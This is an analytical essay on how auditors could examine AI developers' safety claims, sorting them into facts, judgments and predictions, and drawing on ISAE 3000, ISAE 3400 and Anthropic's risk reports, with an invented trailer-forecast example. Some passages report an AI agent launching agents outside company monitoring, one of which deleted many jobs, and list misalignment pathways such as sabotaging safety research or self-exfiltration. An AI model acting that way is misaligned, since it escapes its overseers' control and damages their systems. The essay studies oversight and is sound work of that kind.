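# Auditing predictions and judgments in AI safety frameworks

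## Background: safety frameworks and what an auditor's opinion is

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Most leading developers have one. Some also publish risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about how much risk their models pose. These documents contain statements such as "the model is below the threshold" and "our safeguards are sufficient", which customers, investors and governments usually cannot check. One remedy is to bring in an independent auditor, as companies have long done for their accounts. But company accounts mostly record what has already happened, whereas much of a safety claim is a prediction about what a model will do or a judgment about how much protection is enough.

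### What developers publish

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times since. The policy has worked largely through thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or some other action, such as delaying a release. For example, a model would reach one threshold in the May 2025 version if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

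Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures meant to keep a capable model from causing serious harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, its stricter safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller models that screen conversations and block dangerous answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the files of numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. Anthropic applied these safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so. The decision therefore depended on both test results and the company's judgment of how much those results left open. Someone else could in principle look up or repeat the results, but could not look up the judgment.

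In a risk report, a developer typically describes its tests and safeguards and then argues for a conclusion about the risk that remains. Anthropic publishes such reports, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined some of them as an outside reviewer.

Outside scrutiny of this kind is still thin. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments draw only on public information and publicly available products. Developers who do open their doors generally do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The paper's proposed remedy is what it calls frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts with secure access to confidential material verify a company's safety and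 security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. (A "frontier" model, in the paper's usage, is one no more than a year behind the best.)

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call this kind of job an assurance engagement, and their general standard for it is ISAE 3000. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the standard and national bodies reissue it, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015). It covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, so it is the natural starting point for safety claims, although accountants also have a separate method for examining financial forecasts. Competent practitioners who are not accountants may also use ISAE 3000, provided that they accept rules on ethics, independence and quality control at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

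The standard distinguishes several roles. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, so for a safety framework it is the developer. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report, such as customers, insurers, regulators and perhaps the developer's own board. The engaging party hires the auditor. In AI this will normally be the developer too, so the company being audited chooses its auditor and probably pays for the audit.

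ISAE 3000 also distinguishes the "underlying subject matter" from the "subject matter information", which is the result of measuring or evaluating it against criteria. The underlying subject matter might be a model's ability to help with weapons, and the subject matter information might be a sentence in a risk report placing the model below the threshold. In an attestation engagement, the most common kind, the developer does the measuring and the auditor concludes whether the resulting statement is free from material misstatement, where "material" means roughly large enough to affect what a user of the statement would decide. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Frontier AI auditing as Brundage and colleagues define it seems to include both, since verifying a company's claims is attestation, while evaluating its practices against outside standards is closer to a direct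 engagement.

The benchmarks an auditor measures a statement against are called criteria. The standard defines a misstatement as a difference between the statement and what a proper measurement against the criteria would have produced. Misstatements may be deliberate or accidental, and they include omissions. A statement without criteria therefore cannot be misstated in this sense, because there is nothing for it to differ from. For example, if a developer calls its safeguards "sufficient" without saying what they are sufficient for, the auditor has nothing to test.

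The auditor needs enough evidence to reach a conclusion about the claim ("sufficiency" in the standard), and the evidence must be of good enough quality ("appropriateness"). A thousand test transcripts that the developer selected may be sufficient but not appropriate.

Consulting and agreed-upon procedures can look like auditing but fall outside the definition. In agreed-upon procedures, an accountant carries out checks that the client has decided on in advance and reports the results without drawing an overall conclusion. Much of the current outside testing of AI models probably resembles agreed-upon procedures more than an audit, because a specialist laboratory tests a model before release and reports the scores, and the developer decides what the scores mean.

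### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors do not offer certainty. The standard uses the concept of engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the statement is materially wrong. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the level of assurance must still be meaningful. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants explains "meaningful" as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance covers a wide range between that minimum and reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can provide very different levels of assurance.

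Suppose a developer states in its risk report, "We ran all twelve tests listed in our safety framework on the final version of the model before we released it on 1 June." This is a factual claim with criteria that are easy to find (the list of twelve tests, the released version and the date), and an auditor should be able to determine from records whether it is true.

For reasonable assurance, an auditor might obtain the raw logs of all twelve tests and compare their timestamps with the records of the computers that ran them. The auditor would want proof that the model in the logs was the one that went on sale, perhaps by matching digital fingerprints of the files, since a company can easily test an earlier version and release a later one. Rerunning a few of the tests would help too. If everything held up, the conclusion would take the positive form:

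> In our opinion, the developer's statement that it ran all twelve tests on the final version of the model before release is correct in all material respects.

For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the head of testing, read the internal summary, check it against the list in the framework and follow up anything odd. The conclusion would then take the negative form:

> Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is materially misstated.

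The two sentences mean different things, though a hurried reader could miss the difference. In the first, the auditor vouches for the statement, while in the second, the auditor reports having looked, to a stated extent, and found nothing wrong. The value of the second sentence therefore depends heavily on how hard the auditor looked. An auditor who read one summary and one who spent a week reading the logs could both sign it, as long as each could defend the work as meaningful.

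Sometimes the evidence does not support either sentence. If the logs for two of the tests had disappeared, the auditor could issue a qualified conclusion, vouching for the statement except for those two tests. If too much evidence were missing for an exception to be enough, the standard would require the auditor to disclaim, which means declining to give a conclusion, or to resign where the law allows it. If the auditor found that the developer had run most of the tests on the wrong version, the conclusion would be adverse, meaning that the statement is wrong. Qualified conclusions, disclaimers and adverse conclusions are all called modified opinions.

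Even the positive opinion in this example covers very little. The auditor tells users that the tests took place, on the right model and in time, but expresses no view on the separate questions of whether twelve tests were enough or whether a good score on them means that the model is safe to release.

### AI Assurance Levels

The word "assurance" has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At higher levels, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and examines the company's systems, processes and risks as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception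 by the company.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company asserts. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and it recommends research and pilot audits to make them so.

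The AI Assurance Levels measure something different from limited and reasonable assurance in the accountants' sense. Under ISAE 3000, those two terms describe how much risk of error the auditor has left in an opinion on a particular statement. The AI Assurance Levels, as the paper summarises them, describe how much the auditor can see, how much the auditor must take on trust, and how much of the company the audit covers. Better access lowers the risk of error, so the scales are related, but an audit's level on one does not determine its level on the other. An auditor with modest access might give reasonable assurance that a test took place on a certain day, if the logs were hard to forge. The same auditor might struggle, even with complete access, to say whether a model will stay below a threshold for the next six months. Ruling out deception does not remove that difficulty, because an honest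 developer can still be wrong about the future.

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI systems change so quickly that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want audit findings to include explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, and to expire automatically once a key assumption fails. Commercial assurance has started to move in the same direction. The AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and a company called AIUC have announced a joint product that combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

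### Who has to be audited

The AI safety laws that American states passed in 2025 relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing its risks. As signed, it did not require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, took a broadly similar approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in one respect, because developers who sign its safety chapter commit, with some exceptions, to having independent evaluators assess their most capable models. But signing is voluntary, and evaluating a model is narrower than auditing what a company claims about it.

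At the federal level there is a pledge but no statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies should have: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended; an internal team that checks those controls; an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work; and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

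The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some deadlines on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. The companies are to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

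The result may not be an assurance engagement at all. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection is sound, because ISAE 3000 presupposes binding requirements on these matters. The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the job was to assess whether controls work. According to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Such monitoring is continuous and need not end in an opinion on any particular claim.

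Minimum standards for a company's controls are the obvious criteria for auditing those controls, but they are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. A developer could meet both deadlines and still spend January with an auditor under contract and no agreed criteria for the audit, unless the auditor works from the company's existing safety framework.

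## Facts, judgments and predictions in safety claims

Even with agreed criteria, an auditor needs evidence to check a safety claim, and for some claims the decisive evidence does not exist. Developers often make such claims alongside others that are easy to check. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not believe that the errors posed significant safety risks for a model of that capability, but said that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". An auditor could confirm the errors from bug reports and internal messages. Whether the risks were "significant" depends on the threshold chosen, and the claim about future models concerns systems that Anthropic had not yet built.

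### A test for telling the claims apart

A factual claim is about what someone did or observed, and records or repetition can confirm it. A judgment-based claim is about whether something meets an evaluative standard such as "sufficient", "acceptable" or "reasonable". A predictive claim is about future events, capabilities or behaviour, even if it is written in the present tense. For example, "The model is safe to release" is mostly about what will happen after the release.

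One way to classify a claim is to ask what evidence could settle it. A claim is factual if evidence available today, such as log files or a rerun of the experiment, could settle it. It is judgment-based if two competent people could study all the evidence and still disagree because they apply different standards. It is predictive if the deciding evidence lies in the future. Only predictions can be settled by waiting. In March, anyone can check a prediction that a model will score below 70% on a given test that month, but no later event will show whether a 1% chance of disaster was acceptable.

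A claim about a past event can also be a judgment, if the evidence needed to check it isn't available today. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, recounts an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but concedes that it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Readers therefore have only the company's judgment about the most likely explanation.

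Putting a number on a prediction does not make it factual either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's estimates of the risk of a catastrophe caused by novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. For ten groups the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest figures per decade that thezvi reports. An auditor can easily check the multiplication, but the inputs are forecasts of what a few secretive organisations will do, and thezvi considers several of them too low.

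### How developers word their claims

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates "Factual information" from "Risk analyses" when it lists what a risk report must contain. The factual part covers the dangers considered, the test results and the safeguards in place. The analyses cover the remaining risk, whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The division is useful but imperfect, because the factual part also includes a discussion of how effective the safeguards are, which requires judgment.

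Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for its conclusion about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model works towards ends its developer would object to. The table sorts some wording from the two documents.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What could settle it today |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" (policy) | Predictive, until each date passes | Publication dates, for past reports only |
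| An estimated 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes exposed its written reasoning to grading (risk report) | Factual | Training logs |
| "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (risk report) | Judgment about a hidden fact | Evidence could refute it but hardly prove it |
| "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" (risk report) | Predictive as to harm, judgment-based as to "low" | Nothing completely |
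| "Threat modeling is sufficient" (risk report) | Judgment-based | Nothing, until someone specifies what it must cover |

The last claim in the table concerns eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. thezvi found the list useful but disagreed that ruling out the eight listed dangers comes close to ruling out the unlisted ones, and checking log files would not resolve that disagreement.

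Other developers' frameworks contain the same mixture. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework include an explicit prediction. The company sets an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice must judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now.

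Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that says it "may consider" a pause cannot break that commitment, so an auditor has nothing to test. The wording also matters legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A missed publication date would be much easier to prove than an "insufficient"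 safeguard.

Anthropic's policy has moved away from checkable claims. In October 2024, according to its changelog, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It has since stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, which it found "overly rigid", and now asks for a strong argument instead. There are good safety reasons for these changes, since a fixed test can miss a new danger or raise an alarm too early. But auditors now have to judge whether an argument is strong rather than check whether a model passed a listed test. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is.

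### "The model is below the threshold"

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development if it could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Part of the evidence is CoBench, an internal test that thezvi describes. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that came up at Anthropic and have since been solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an unreleased model, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

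The scores are facts. With access to the models and the problems, an auditor could run the test again.

Before Anthropic can conclude from the scores that a model is "below the threshold", it has to judge that the test drew out the model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. Repeated failures cannot prove that a test drew out the model's full ability, although one better result can refute it.

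Anthropic also has to judge that the test represents the real danger. A researcher has to decide what to work on next as well as diagnose old problems. The 85% threshold is Anthropic's estimate of the score at which the ability to diagnose old problems implies the ability to choose new ones. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 60%, Model 2's score would have exceeded it.

The claim also contains a prediction. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, and the next one is due three to six months after publication. Anthropic says in its policy that it wants these reports to stay applicable for several months. It promises a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in the meantime, but an existing model can also become more capable when users find better prompts or connect it to better tools. The policy once allowed for this with a sixfold safety buffer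 between current models and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine with confidence how large the buffer should be.

The threshold would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. This makes prediction part of the definition. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined effect of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an effect of 9 × 9 = 81. An auditor could check the observed rate against data, at least roughly. But the rate without AI's help is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, "plausible" calls for a judgment, and "expect" is a forecast.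 A claim that the company is below this threshold therefore depends partly on what the company expects to happen.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data, so lack of access alone can hardly explain its disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's wording on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers, so any statement that a model is above or below the threshold needs to specify the version.

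### "Our safeguards are sufficient"

This claim begins by describing safeguards, all of which an auditor can inspect. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic says its safeguards include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, attempts to break its own defences, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls.

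Whether a safeguard is running is a separate question of fact from whether it exists. Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap covered about 50,000 people whom only the contracting firms had vetted, ai.rud.is reports. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations it had retained. Excluding deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. During those eleven months, a general claim that Anthropic ran classifiers on its models would have been true for most customers but false for these contractors. An auditor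 who checked only that the classifiers existed would have missed the problem.

Then someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's standard for this threshold is that individuals and small teams should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and it rates the risk as "low". thezvi observes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium". Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low", because the classifier gap showed that the rating had depended on a false factual assumption.

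Finally, calling a safeguard "sufficient" involves a prediction about attackers. Anthropic writes that it expects to keep meeting its standard but cannot guarantee this when attackers continually adapt. The claim also covers only some attackers. According to ai.rud.is, the controls on model weights are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways of breaking in. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to access its models' abilities, so a safeguard could become insufficient even if it doesn't change.

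### Hard cases

Some common statements are hard to classify as facts, judgments or predictions. "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold", which was Anthropic's position on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes the developer's evidence, so it would remain true even if the model later turned out to be well below the threshold. If the safety framework specified that a score under 50% on a named test is enough to rule out a crossing, the statement would be factual, and an auditor could check it by looking up the score. Without such a rule, it is a judgment about how much doubt is acceptable.

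In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A developer could conclude either "does not cross" or "cannot rule out" from much the same test results, depending on how much proof it demands. An auditor should therefore ask for the standard of proof before looking at the results.

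Taken literally, "We believe that the risk is low" is a factual claim about what the company believes. An auditor could use emails and minutes to check whether the people who signed the report believed it. This is worth checking because a developer could publish a conclusion that its own experts reject. But readers mainly want to know whether the risk is low, and an audit opinion that covers only the company's sincerity would mislead them.

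When a company promises to pause if some condition is met, an auditor can establish now that the company made the promise, who has the power to carry it out and whether anyone has planned for it. The claim that the company will keep the promise is a prediction, and deciding whether the condition has been met often takes judgment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in narrower circumstances. For example, it promises to do so if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed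 that it had a significant lead. The company remains free to pause in other cases.

An auditor who confirmed in 2024 that the document contained the original promise would have been right, but readers would have learned little about 2026 from that. The promise may also never be tested, because its condition may never arise. In advance, an auditor can usefully check only whether the condition is clear enough for an outsider to recognise and whether the company can change the promise just before it would apply.

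### Other ways of classifying safety claims

Engineers in fields such as aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify the claims in AI safety cases as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based. They classify the arguments as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative, and sort the evidence into types that range from test results to expert opinion and formal proof. They expect the categories to overlap in real cases.

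Stelling and colleagues summarise another classification, which groups safety arguments by the reason given for thinking a model safe. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (an alignment argument). "The model is below the threshold" is normally an inability argument, and "our safeguards are sufficient" is normally a control argument.

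These schemes help a developer build a case and a reviewer find gaps in it, but they do not show which parts an auditor can settle with present evidence. For example, Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, and one of their examples is that a model cannot perform some harmful task. By the test used here, an auditor would need to split that claim into test results, a judgment about the testing and, if anyone will rely on the claim later, a prediction.

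Lee and colleagues also point out that developers often lack a firm standard of safety and instead argue that their system is no worse than an existing one. An auditor can test both systems, so this replaces part of the judgment with a measurement. Someone must still judge whether the existing system was safe enough to serve as the comparison.

### Verification and validation

Outside accounting, ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard that sets requirements for organisations that check other people's claims, distinguishes claims about the past from claims about the future. It uses "verification" for checking whether a claim about past events or results already obtained is true, and "validation" for checking whether a claim about an intended future use or projected outcome is plausible.

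ISO 14064-3 applies the distinction to greenhouse gases. A checker verifies a factory's statement of last year's emissions by examining meter readings and fuel bills. If a company says that a new forest will absorb a certain amount of carbon over twenty years, there is nothing to measure yet, so the checker validates the statement by examining whether its assumptions, methods and stated limitations are reasonable. The standard applies levels of assurance, such as "reasonable" and "limited", only to historical information.

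The terms "verification" and "validation" can cause confusion in AI because software engineers usually use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification and "validation" for checking that it meets its users' needs. Brundage and colleagues use "verify" for a company's safety claims in general. In the ISO sense, an auditor can verify only the factual part of those claims and would have to validate the predictions.

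Anthropic's policy contains a similar split between verification and validation, though it doesn't use those terms. About once a year, Anthropic is to commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so it is close to verification. The policy also provides for outside experts to assess the reasoning in some of Anthropic's risk reports, which is closer to validation but also covers judgments.

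Neither verification nor validation determines what counts as acceptable, because both ISO standards, like ISAE 3000, require the checker to use criteria that someone has already specified. Validation also establishes less than verification, since a validator finds only that a prediction is plausible. For example, a validator might find in July that a model will plausibly stay below a threshold until January, but a new prompting technique might take the model over the threshold in September. The prediction would have been wrong, but the July finding that it was plausible could still have been correct.

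## How auditors examine financial forecasts

Accountants often have to examine predictions that nobody can check yet. A company that wants a bank loan or plans to sell shares may publish a forecast of its sales or profits, and lenders and investors may want someone independent to examine it first. The international standard for this work is ISAE 3400, *The Examination of Prospective Financial Information*, which the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes in its handbook. Prospective financial information means figures based on assumptions about future events and the company's possible actions. Management is responsible for the figures and the assumptions behind them, and the auditor's examination is meant to make the figures more credible.

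ISAE 3400 does not cover predictions expressed in general or narrative terms, such as management's commentary in an annual report, although many of its procedures may suit them. Most AI safety claims are expressed in words, so an auditor could use those procedures to examine them but could not properly report under the standard.

An invented example shows the method at work. A small company makes bicycle trailers and sold 10,000 of them in 2025 at £200 each, for total sales of £2 million. In January 2026 it applies for a bank loan and gives the bank a sales forecast for the year, which rests on three assumptions:

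- Existing customers will buy 5% more trailers than last year, or 10,500.
- A chain of shops will buy another 1,000 under a new contract.
- The price will rise by 4%, to £208.

The forecast is therefore 11,500 × £208 = £2,392,000, nearly 20% more than in 2025. The bank asks for an auditor's report on it.

### Forecasts and projections

The trailer company expects all of these things to happen, so they are best-estimate assumptions. Under ISAE 3400, figures based only on best-estimate assumptions are a forecast. A hypothetical assumption is one management makes for a "what if" calculation without necessarily expecting it to come true. Figures based on hypothetical assumptions, alone or mixed with best estimates, are a projection.

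Suppose the owner also wants to know what would happen if the company sold 3,000 trailers a year in Germany. The company has no German orders and has not decided whether to seek any, so the resulting figures would be a projection. A document can contain both a forecast and a projection, for example a forecast for one year followed by a projection for five. Start-ups often need projections because they have little experience to base expectations on.

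The type of assumption determines how much evidence the auditor needs. For best-estimate assumptions, the auditor must obtain evidence that they are "not unreasonable". Hypothetical assumptions only have to be consistent with the purpose of the information. For both kinds of document, the auditor also needs evidence that management prepared the figures properly from the assumptions, disclosed every material assumption and its type, and used accounting principles consistent with the company's past accounts.

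Safety claims can contain hypothetical assumptions too. A developer might write "if nobody steals the model's weights, our safeguards will prevent serious misuse" without predicting whether anyone will steal them. An auditor would first have to find out whether the developer expects the weights to stay secure or is only exploring what would happen if they did.

### When to refuse the work

Before accepting the work, the auditor considers what the figures are for, who will receive them, what kinds of assumptions they contain, and which items and period they cover. The auditor must refuse the work or withdraw from it if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or the figures will be inappropriate for their intended use.

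The auditor would refuse a forecast of 100,000 trailers from a workshop that can make 12,000, because it is clearly unrealistic. They could accept the German projection for the owner but refuse it for a bank. The owner could use it to decide whether to expand, but a bank that took it as a prediction of the company's income might lend too much.

If the auditor accepts the engagement, the auditor and the client agree on terms, normally in an engagement letter. The letter records that management is responsible for the assumptions and must give the auditor all relevant information and source data used to develop them.

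### The company's record and the period covered

The auditor has to know the business well enough to judge whether management has identified all the significant assumptions, because an assumption nobody has written down is easy to miss. Suppose a trailer company buys all its wheels from one supplier. Its forecast depends on that supplier delivering on time, but its list of assumptions does not mention wheels. An auditor who had visited the workshop would probably ask about them.

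The auditor also studies how the company makes its forecasts, including the experience of the people who prepare them, the controls over the process, the documents that support the assumptions and any statistical techniques. Part of this work is to compare earlier forecasts with what happened and to find the reasons for large differences. The trailer company's record is poor:

| Year | Forecast sales | Actual sales | Shortfall |
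|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £1.80 million | £1.71 million | 5% |
| 2024 | £2.00 million | £1.86 million | 7% |
| 2025 | £2.20 million | £2.00 million | 9% |

The finance director blames late deliveries of wheels. The auditor could test this explanation against delivery records and cancelled orders, and would want to know whether the supplier has become more reliable. If sales in 2026 fell short of the forecast by 7%, the average shortfall over the three years, they would be about £2.22 million.

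ISAE 3400 sets no minimum accuracy for a company's past forecasts, so the auditor has to decide how much that record matters. An auditor can still examine the forecasts of a company with no record, such as a start-up, but would consider how the lack of history affects the work. An AI developer's predictions could be compared with events in the same way if they were specific enough. Nobody could calculate the error in "the risk is low" the way they could calculate that a sales forecast was off by 9%.

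The auditor can also compare the new assumptions with past accounts, if those accounts are reliable. The auditor first finds out whether anyone audited or reviewed them. If the trailer company really sold 9,000 trailers in 2025, growth of 5% from existing customers would bring the total to only 9,450.

Assumptions become more speculative the further ahead a forecast extends, so a forecast should cover only the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. ISAE 3400 sets no fixed limit. A company introducing a new product may be able to forecast only a short period, divided into weeks or months, while one whose only business is a building on a long lease may reasonably forecast much further ahead. The appropriate period also depends on the length of the company's operating cycle and the needs of the people who will use the forecast.

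These considerations can conflict. A bank making a five-year loan would like a five-year forecast, but the trailer company's contract with the chain lasts one year. The company could perhaps offer a projection for the remaining four years. Developers who predict a new AI model's capabilities seem closer to the company with the new product than to the one with the building.

### Evidence for the assumptions

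How much the auditor tests depends on how likely a material misstatement is, how competent management is at forecasting, how much the figures depend on management's judgment, how good the underlying data are, and what the auditor knows from earlier work. For best-estimate assumptions, the auditor looks for evidence from inside and outside the company, compares the assumptions with past results, and considers whether the company can carry out its plans.

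To check the assumption about existing customers, the auditor might examine last year's sales to each of them and the orders they have already placed for spring. If these customers buy 5% more trailers at a 4% higher price, sales to them will grow by 9.2%. The company's total sales grew by 8.8% in 2024 and 7.5% in 2025. The assumption is a little optimistic, but an auditor could accept it as not unreasonable.

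The contract with the chain is stronger evidence than a trend, because another company has signed it. The auditor would still read it and might ask the chain to confirm it. If the chain has promised to buy 1,000 trailers but can cancel at 60 days' notice, the contract supports the assumption but doesn't guarantee it. To check the price assumption, the auditor could look at the new price list, competitors' prices and whether customers left after earlier increases. The workshop can make 12,000 trailers a year, so the planned 11,500 are within its capacity.

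The assumption that the company will sell 3,000 trailers in Germany is hypothetical, so the auditor does not need evidence for it, as long as there is no reason to think it clearly unrealistic. But the auditor must consider whether management has worked out all the assumption's significant consequences. Production would rise to 14,500 trailers, 2,500 more than the workshop can make, so the projection would need to include the cost of a larger workshop or of paying another manufacturer. ISAE 3400 gives a similar example.

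### Recalculation and sensitivity

The auditor then checks that management has calculated the figures correctly from the assumptions. This includes redoing the arithmetic and looking for inconsistencies between parts of the document. If the sales forecast assumes 11,500 trailers but the materials budget assumes 11,000, and each trailer needs £120 of materials, the budget is £60,000 too low. An auditor engaged to examine only the sales forecast would still have to consider how it relates to production and costs.

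ISAE 3400 also tells the auditor to focus on areas where a small change would have a material effect on the results. The auditor can change the trailer company's assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Sales | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The chain cancels before buying anything | £2,184,000 | −£208,000 |
| Existing customers buy no more than in 2025 | £2,288,000 | −£104,000 |
| The price stays at £200 | £2,300,000 | −£92,000 |

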